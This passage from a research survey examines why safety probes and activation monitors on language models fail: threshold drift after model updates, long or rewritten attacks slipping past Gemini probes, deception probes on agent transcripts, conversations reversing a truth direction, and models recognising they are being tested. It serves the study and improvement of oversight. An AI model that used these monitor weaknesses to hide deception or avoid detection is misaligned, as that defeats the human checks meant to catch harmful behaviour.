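An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on $T$, so it can't show how many alarms a deployed monitor will raise. For a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 15% means 150,000.

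### How often the ranking gets worse

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and measured their AUROC again after twelve kinds of update. With four monitors, six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,520 comparisons:

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
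|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is what one would expect from the Lucas critique. Merging a LoRA addition into the weights barely changes the model's function, and it did not affect the probes.

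The table has fewer independent cases than it appears to, because all the fine-tuning results, leaving out the merged copies, come from eight fine-tuned models, four for each original. Duan concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, but the difference between 43% and 54% may come from the training data. The LoRA figure pools training on general instructions, safety and privacy, while the QLoRA runs used only safety data.

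The monitors also differed widely. The last column below shows how much AUROC each monitor would lose if the distance between its average harmful and harmless scores shrank by a fifth. These losses are calculated, not measured, and assume that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Fell by at least 0.05, all updates | Loss if separation shrinks by a fifth |
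|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the prompt | 0.848 | 57% | 0.053 |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 36% | 0.045 |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | 21% | 0.028 |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.993 | 8% | 0.018 |

The monitors with the lowest initial AUROC failed most often, and the same relative damage to every monitor would push only the personal-information monitor past the 0.05 cut-off. Differences in initial AUROC may therefore explain part of the sevenfold difference between monitors.

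Duan suggests that the personal-information monitor also got worse because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to rewrite text containing such information. By the same reasoning, safety training should have damaged the refusal-compliance monitor, but it hardly did. Despite its name, that monitor uses labels that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe, so it doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. It may have held up because a model can learn to respond differently to unsafe prompts without changing how it recognises them.

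Monitors that read the model's answer instead of the prompt may be more fragile. In a small check of 12 comparisons, their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for monitors that read the prompt. Duan also found that measurements made before an update partly predict which monitors will fail.

### False alarms at the old threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how many false alarms a monitor raises if its threshold stays the same, which Duan didn't measure. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models. They trained each probe on the older model to recognise harmful requests, set the threshold for 1% false positives, and applied both unchanged to the newer model.

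In the worst of their 18 main tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them, so by Duan's criteria every one of these monitors was still fine. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
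| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to RL | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
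| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to RL | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The ratios are averages over many random splits of the harmless prompts, which is why the first isn't exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

The last row is arguably the most worrying, because operators will probably notice a large number of false alarms, but a monitor that has started to flag too few prompts looks as if it's working well. In this case, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts, up from about a quarter.

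Most of the failures are less relevant to deployed systems than they look. Eight of the ten large increases come from a group of tests that mainly compared base models with their chat versions, and few developers would keep using a base model's probe on a chat model. Shire and Kim also gave those chat models plain text without the usual chat template. In their other nine tests, which mostly updated models that were already post-trained, only three thresholds failed. They can't separate the effect of the type of update from the effect of the prompt format. However, *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission they describe, also found smaller threshold shifts when the starting model was already post-trained.

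How the probe reads the prompt also affects the results. Shire and Kim repeated the three tests in which the prompt format changed along with the weights, this time using probes that read only the last token. Two thresholds became too strict and produced too few alarms. The alarm rate for the third, at OLMo's SFT stage, stayed within a factor of two of its old value.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves with LoRA, using either general instructions or safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general instructions and 21 times the target with safety data. Longer training didn't make either figure worse. They did only one training run per dataset, but the result resembles what happened to circuits under SFT, where the content of the training data mattered more than the amount.

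### Why AUROC misses the problem

If a probe's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold set for 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The ranking of prompts by score stays the same.

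This simple model comes close to the worst case. Assume that harmful scores have the same spread and average 2.06 standard deviations more than harmless ones, which gives roughly the right detection rate before the update:

| | Model, before | Model, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.0% | 15.2% | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 39.5% | 84.9% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
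| AUROC | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.911 |

A change in spread has a similar effect. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of harmless scores after the update, the new rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average stays the same but the spread grows by half, the rate rises from 1% to 6%.

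To test this explanation, Shire and Kim took the old harmless scores, shifted and stretched them to match the new average and spread, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. The resulting change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73% when they only shifted the scores. Many of those comparisons were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 where it had changed more, the full method came this close in 77% and shifting alone in 41%. The method uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain the change in false alarms but not forecast it.

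Choosing a looser target doesn't help much. With a 5% target, the same shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false alarm rate to about 36%. The increase is sevenfold instead of fifteenfold, but it adds more than twice as many false alarms.

In Lucas critique terms, the threshold is a reduced-form relation because the developer fitted it to the scores of one checkpoint. The ranking of prompts was much more reliable than the threshold in these tests, although Duan's results show that it can fail too.

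### Refitting, realigning and resetting

Refitting the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 of Duan's comparisons. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), each new model needs a new probe and new labels. The new labels are necessary when the label depends on the model's own answer, for example whether it was deceptive. If the label describes only the prompt, the developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model.

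Wu and Wei also measured how many labels a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer and judges whether statements are true needed 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and 8,200 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. Their fitted curve implies that getting 95% of the way takes 19 times as many labels, or about 4,600 and 156,000 respectively. Refitting a probe may therefore take far fewer labels on large models.

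Realignment keeps the old probe and translates the new activations for it. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ as closely as possible to the old one. The score becomes

$$s = w \cdot (Ah') + b.$$

Duan found that 111 of 216 comparisons needed repair, and realignment repaired them all. A repair counted as successful if it regained half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. This is a low standard, but the actual recovery was much better. The personal-information monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random maps, and maps fitted to mismatched prompts, made the probes worse.

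Other evidence is less favourable. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, followed probes through the post-training of two models. Realignment closed much of the gap between the original probe and a refitted one, but in some cases it fell short of the refitted probe or did worse than leaving the original unchanged.

Shire and Kim also tried realignment and checked the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Duan hadn't specified how to fit $A$, so they used two methods, ridge regression and a rotation. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. This is probably because both methods make the activations match well on average, which doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still separates the top 1% of harmless scores from the rest.

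In their own, simpler repair, the developer runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moves the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. In the nine tests that mainly compared base and chat models, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target.

| Repair | What the developer needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | Labelled prompts | Most of the lost ranking; the new probe needs its own threshold |
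| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both models | Usually the ranking, often not the false-positive rate |
| Reset the threshold | Prompts known to be harmless, similar to those that set the old threshold | The false-positive rate, not the ranking |

The two papers' recommendations are compatible because they address different faults. If a probe now scores harmful prompts below harmless ones, moving the threshold can't fix it. Realigning the probe can, but the developer then has to check the threshold again. Resetting the threshold can also reveal that the update made detection slightly harder. In the Mistral case, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after the update with the old threshold, and 35.1% after the reset. The 79.1% rate therefore depended on accepting the extra false alarms.

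A developer first has to notice that the false-positive rate has changed. Across 156 comparisons covering many layers, a check based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting alarms on the stored harmless prompts caught 94% of these cases, but also wrongly flagged 11% of the unaffected cases.

### Probes that don't rely on one model's coordinates

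In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the angle between directions in the old and new models was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked. Tsatsos applied probes from base models to later versions that developers had trained on another model's outputs. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. In two instruction-tuned models, the direction had rotated by just 17 degrees, and AUROC changed by +0.027 and +0.006.

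A probe at 30 degrees to the new direction still picks up 87% of the separation along it, because the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. The ranking also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. As with Duan's and Shire and Kim's results, though, a stable AUROC does not show whether the threshold still works. Shire and Kim report that the transferred probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

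Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the original coordinates altogether. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by how far its activation $h$ is from each anchor's activation $a_i$, measured as an angle:

$$r_i = \arccos\!\left(\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\|h\|\,\|a_i\|}\right).$$

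The probe reads the list $r_1, \dots, r_k$ instead of $h$. If two models arrange prompts similarly, the lists will be similar even if the models have different numbers of layers and dimensions. In the "global" version, $h$ combines activations from many layers.

Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on one model and applied them to another from a different training run. They first used other models to choose the best source, and the probes then kept 85% to 99% of their advantage over chance, depending on the task. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance on trivia questions.

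They also tested the method on updates, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on examples of refusals. AUROC is in percentage points here:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The combined version was clearly the most stable, but it's unclear how much the anchors contributed. In the larger model, anchors at a single layer did worse than ordinary probes, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers. In these tests the anchors' activations came from the original model, and recomputing them in the updated model didn't reliably help. These results don't fit the explanation that anchors help because they rotate along with the other activations.

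The method can also fail. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a maths solution would turn out correct had an AUROC of 52.4, close to chance, when applied to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 78.7, so the information was present, but the decision rule learned from other models didn't fit it.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

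Even a successful refitted probe can't show whether the model still uses the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, 2026) studied this in a version of Olmo-3-7B that its developers had trained with RL on coding problems. Each test prompt listed ten entities with a one-word task for each, added distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task.

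Over 2,400 RL steps, the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint showed no trend. The model may still have encoded the answers but used them less. The evidence is thin, however, because the analysis used only five checkpoints. With five points, a rank test can detect a trend at the 5% level only if the values always rise or always fall from one checkpoint to the next.

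In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy did decline, from 86.4% to 71.4% for a probe frozen on the base model and to 79.2% for refitted probes. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's tests. Some of the information may have disappeared or become harder for a linear probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha haven't released the data and code behind all of these results, so other researchers can't yet check them fully.

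A probe can find the right answer every time the model gets it wrong, even when that information also reaches the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the model's last internal state records which. The model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right, so it always answers A. A probe on the internal state would correct every one of its errors, but the right answer can also be read from the score for B.

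To test whether Pythia-1.4B discards the information before producing its output scores, they trained one decoder on the model's final internal state and another on those scores. The two did about equally well on the errors of the fully trained model, so this small test gives no sign that the information is discarded.

Intervening on the activations tests more directly whether a model uses what a probe finds. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the fully trained Pythia model's activations towards the answer its probe had found, accuracy rose from 32% to 75%, so the later layers can evidently respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when nobody intervenes, because a strong enough push may influence the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

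How much this matters depends on the purpose of the probe. A probe used as an alarm for harmful requests only requires that the information is present in the model and the threshold is right. A probe used to explain why the model refuses such requests also requires that the model acts on that information. Shire and Kim mention another anonymous submission, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression* (2026), which found that a probe's stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that a compressed model still refuses, so the alarm could still detect harmful requests after the model had started to answer them.

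## Unchanged weights on new inputs

A probe can detect an attack in a short prompt and miss the same attack in a long document, even though the model's weights have not changed. The researcher had described only part of the function the model computes. This failure falls outside the Lucas critique because the function itself is the same as before.

Suppose an attention head responds to $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated. In the researcher's data, $u$ has a variance of 1 and $v$ a variance of 0.04, so a description that mentions only $u$ accounts for $1/1.04$, or 96%, of the variation. In another kind of text, where $v$ varies as much as $u$, the same description accounts for 50%. The researcher could correct the description by studying the head on the new text, without having to predict the effects of any training.

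### Simplified models of bracket matching

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this problem in two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets. The training text had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, by keeping only the directions along which they vary most in the training data.

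The simplified model with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was correct about 75% of the time. At depths 11 and 12, a simplified model with eight directions failed in some cases that the original got right.

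Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deep nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

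The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, while harder cases require finer information. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network with the same problem. Keeping the two strongest directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

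Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was large for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar input doesn't always cause a failure.

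### The Mary and John circuit on altered sentences

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one for the Mary and John task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described it as 26 attention heads of seven kinds in GPT-2 small. In the usual summary, the circuit lists the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one.

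Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote sentences on which this procedure should fail. In one version, they added "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so removing duplicates leaves no answer. A third version mentions Mary three times. They measured how strongly the model and the circuit preferred Mary to John, using 200 prompts per version:

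| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still preferred Mary, so the usual summary doesn't describe its behavior on these sentences. Faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain.

This result comes from how researchers test circuits. To run a circuit alone, they overwrite every path outside it with average values. In the original circuit, the only path into the heads that detect duplicates starts at the second "John". On the new sentences, the full model also detects that Mary is a duplicate, which makes it less confident. The test removes that information, so the isolated circuit always suppresses John and gets the right answer.

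Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the full model on the new sentences. These circuits needed all 26 original heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 more edges when Mary appears twice and 20 more when she appears three times. Their faithfulness was 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. The researchers had started from the original circuit, which made them more likely to find reuse, but separate tests of every head also ranked the original ones as most important.

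The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Most of the heads did keep their functions, but the three-step procedure did much worse. The full model performs better when Mary's name comes first, because one early head mostly attends to whichever name appears first, and the procedure gives no reason to expect this.

In 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested hint-following heads, and Rai and colleagues tested variants of a task. Both groups also found that circuits depend on the kind of prompt.

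### Can circuits predict where a model will fail?

If a model uses different circuits for inputs that call for the same procedure, it may not have learned a general procedure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures how similar a model's circuits are across versions of a task. For each version, it scores the edges between model components by how much disabling them increases the model's error. Two versions have similar circuits if their scores rank the edges in a similar order.

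Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B for all 64 length combinations of one- to eight-digit numbers. The circuits fell into about five groups at a rank correlation cut-off of 0.6. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with it second. Swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, though a model that had learned addition properly would treat both orders alike.

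In a second test, Sun added brackets to logical expressions such as "not True". If "not" is the only operator, brackets don't change the answer, but the model phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits and its performance fell by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits differed again, but accuracy held steady, and Sun counts this difference as a good sign. To judge whether a difference in circuits is a good sign, a researcher therefore has to know in advance which inputs should share a procedure, which is much harder for open-ended tasks than for logic.

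The number of groups also depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.4 there is one group for addition, and near 1 almost every combination of lengths forms its own group. Different circuits can perform the same task, as Makou and colleagues found for copying.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict failures one answer at a time. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method works like this:

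1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the activations that carries a key step of the calculation, such as the comparison with a bound.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and store that part.
3. Insert it into runs on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. If these runs now give the model's answer to the new prompt, predict that the answer is right.

An answer that stays the same across many changes of background probably came from the mechanism rather than an incidental feature of the prompt. Across five tasks, the method improved average AUROC on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods. But it has to run the model on the new prompt first, so it flags answers that are likely to be wrong rather than predicting the model's behavior in advance.

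*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares many small models on a bracket task and on forming English questions. It uses their attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule each model will follow on unfamiliar ones. Some patterns predicted this well even though disabling them suggested that they worked against the predicted behaviour. A pattern may therefore help predict a behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

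### Probes on million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) examines how well probes work on the range of inputs that a commercial model receives. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the tests included prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which the researchers placed an attack before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. They also tested the probes on conversations that gradually turn malicious and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

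The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, with the share of long harmless prompts it flagged in the last column:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
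| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens, which dilutes a short attack. For example, if an attack has 100 tokens that score 5 each, its average is 5 on its own. Among 899,900 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average drops to −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

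Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the attack but causes false alarms. If each position in a harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The probe that uses the highest moving average also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

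The activations evidently still contained the information, because probes trained only on short prompts could find long attacks when they combined the token scores differently. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe, the fifth in the table, uses the highest average score over any ten neighbouring tokens. It does not need to be trained on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.

Changing how a probe combines scores solved only part of the problem. The preferred probe still missed 42% of rewritten attacks and 26% of gradual ones, even though its training data included gradual attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks when asked to classify them, so the difficulty isn't limited to probes. The researchers got the best results by sending only uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to the full model. Their findings helped Google deploy such probes in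 Gemini.

### Deception and agent transcripts

AI agents produce long records of tool calls and results, which look different from the short statements that researchers often use to train deception probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents' transcripts and found that a probe can rank transcripts well but work poorly as an alarm, as Shire and Kim found after model updates. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set for 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

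The transcripts came from Gemini, but the probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The result therefore concerns how well a model recognises falsification in a transcript, and provides little evidence about whether a probe can detect deception in the deceiving model.

A single deception probe may also be too general. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the three best for only eight of the 16 kinds, and many probes detected some kinds easily, so the probes probably share a general signal. It is still unknown whether they work on agents. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares models told to deceive with models that deceive unprompted, and finds that success at detecting deception doesn't always go with success at controlling it.

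### When a conversation changes what a direction means

So far the model has computed a fixed function on different inputs. That is also true when it learns from examples in its prompt, but then the distinction between extrapolation and re-optimisation becomes less clear. If $c$ is the conversation so far and $q$ is a question, the model computes

$$r_c(q) = f(c, q).$$

The function $f$ stays the same, but each conversation produces a different rule $r_c$ for answering questions. An explanation found with an empty prompt describes only one of these rules.

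A model with unchanged weights is like the households in Lucas's case, which keep the same tastes but change their decisions when they learn something about policy. The weights correspond to the tastes, and the conversation supplies the new information. The important difference is that a researcher who can anticipate a conversation can run the model on it and observe the new rule directly.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that such a change can reverse a probe. They used yes-or-no questions to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

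$$\sum_q \big[\phi(q, a_{\text{true}}) - \phi(q, a_{\text{false}})\big].$$

A positive margin means true answers score higher overall. The margin became negative when the conversation included a statement that it was "opposite day" and two examples of reversed answers.

The probe might have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe to separate true from false on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They then replayed one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation turned negative.

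The chakra conversation is stronger evidence than the questions about a model's consciousness, because nobody can be sure of the right answers to those. The direction may follow what the model would assert in its current role, which is usually true. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect, which fits this explanation.

Testing the probe on general knowledge mid-conversation wouldn't have revealed the problem. The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, since researchers label a feature on the assumption that it means the same thing throughout a text. It also affects steering, since pushing the activations along one direction had very different effects at different points in the conversation.

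### Models that can tell they are being tested

Developers usually study a model in tests before releasing it to users. If the model can tell these settings apart and responds differently, an explanation based on the tests may not apply after release. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

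They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in wording, such as "You are talking to a real user" versus "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token and averaged it over the pairs. A prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto this average difference. They then tested whether the scores distinguished questions in the honesty benchmark MASK from real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

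In every model, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, though some layers were below chance. Random directions stayed near 0.5. This is decent evidence that the direction is special, but benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic, style and length, and matching the 16 pairs doesn't remove those differences from the test.

A probe's success on one benchmark may not carry over to another, even when the model's weights and the probe stay the same. For Nemotron 49B, Heidari and colleagues also averaged the probe's scores over all tokens and used maths and trivia questions to determine which setting a high score indicated. On MASK, the ranking reversed, with an AUROC of about 0.3, so a high score tended to indicate the wrong setting.

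#### What the probe predicts about the model's words

Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check whether the models' outputs on 1,000 MASK prompts mentioned being tested, with ratings from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because of that awareness). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated 0. The ratings' correlation with the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no stronger than their correlation with scores from a random direction.

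The weak correlation is less surprising given that all the prompts were tests and nearly all the ratings were zero, which left little variation to predict. The ratings also depend on the instructions to the judge. With a looser 0–100 scale, GPT-5.4 gave positive ratings to 57–67% of outputs from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3–6% on the original scale. The researchers examined 80 outputs that the two scales rated very differently, and only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, so the original scale seems more accurate.

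Steering gave a clearer result. Pushing activations towards the "evaluation" side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo-3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo-3-32B. The direction can therefore influence a model's statements about being tested. Pushing the other way didn't reliably lower the ratings, which were already close to zero. None of these experiments measured whether the models behaved better when they detected a test.

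#### The same direction after each training stage

Heidari and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Olmo-3 checkpoints. The probe directions in the base model and the post-trained versions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Among the SFT, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints, the similarity was at least 0.998. Most of the change therefore happened by the end of SFT, though some of it may reflect the base models' unfamiliarity with chat prompts.

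Behaviour changed even though the direction stayed stable. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness rose from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% in the reasoning model. The abstract's claim that steering became more effective at every stage holds only for the smaller model. In the larger one, it worked best on the base model, less well after SFT and DPO, and better again in the reasoning model.

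### Park's case against fine-grained prediction

Some people doubt that better tests and readouts could ever make detailed explanations reliable in new settings. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park (2022) argues this from computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its future with less computation than it takes to run the system. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for an invasive species, because the outcome depends on too many interactions, some of which create entirely new conditions.

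Park expects advanced AI systems to resemble the second case once they interact with a complex environment. Even for someone who knew the circuits, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do would then be to run it in an exact copy of that environment. If the environment is unknown, only coarse models based on sound principles have a chance of predicting the system's behaviour. An ecologist, for example, may be able to predict the mix of trees in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Coarse predictions are more robust because they are less specific. Park therefore favours simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions available to an AI.

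The most effective objection in the comments is that fine-grained findings can support coarse predictions. Someone who found a search procedure and a component that recognises winning positions inside the chess program AlphaZero could predict that it will usually win, even though nobody can list its moves without running it. Another commenter pointed out that people predict one another fairly well from goals and habits, although brains are at least as complex as ecosystems. Park largely accepts both points, but replies that inferring goals from internal data relies on assumptions that may fail in a new environment. A commenter objected that Park had switched from asking for predictions that are likely to hold to asking for guaranteed ones, which hardly any science provides.

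The evidence partly supports Park. In GPT-2, the general roles of the attention heads carried over to new sentences better than the exact procedure did. In bracket matching, the coarse description, that the head attends to only one token, held up on more tests than the detailed descriptions fitted to data. But it failed on deeply nested brackets, so a coarse description isn't guaranteed to hold on new inputs.

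Internal details can help predict what a model does on new inputs, so the strong version of the argument, that they never help, is wrong. Huang and colleagues used internal variables to predict errors on unfamiliar prompts better than earlier methods did. Attention patterns on familiar text also predicted how small models would generalise. The Gemini probes use detailed activations to make one coarse prediction, much as the AlphaZero objection suggests.

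The failures also had ordinary causes, such as discarding directions, deleting paths and averaging over too many tokens. Researchers could fix some of these failures without simulating the whole system. Park could fairly answer that researchers found most of the causes afterwards, just as ecologists can often explain an outcome they failed to predict. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

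Park's main concern is an agent whose actions change its environment over a long period, and this case has the least evidence. The circuit studies used single prompts, and the *AgentDecept* probes were applied to transcripts of finished runs. A fair test would use findings from one environment to predict what an agent will do in another before anyone runs it there.

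## Predicting and shaping further training from a model's internals

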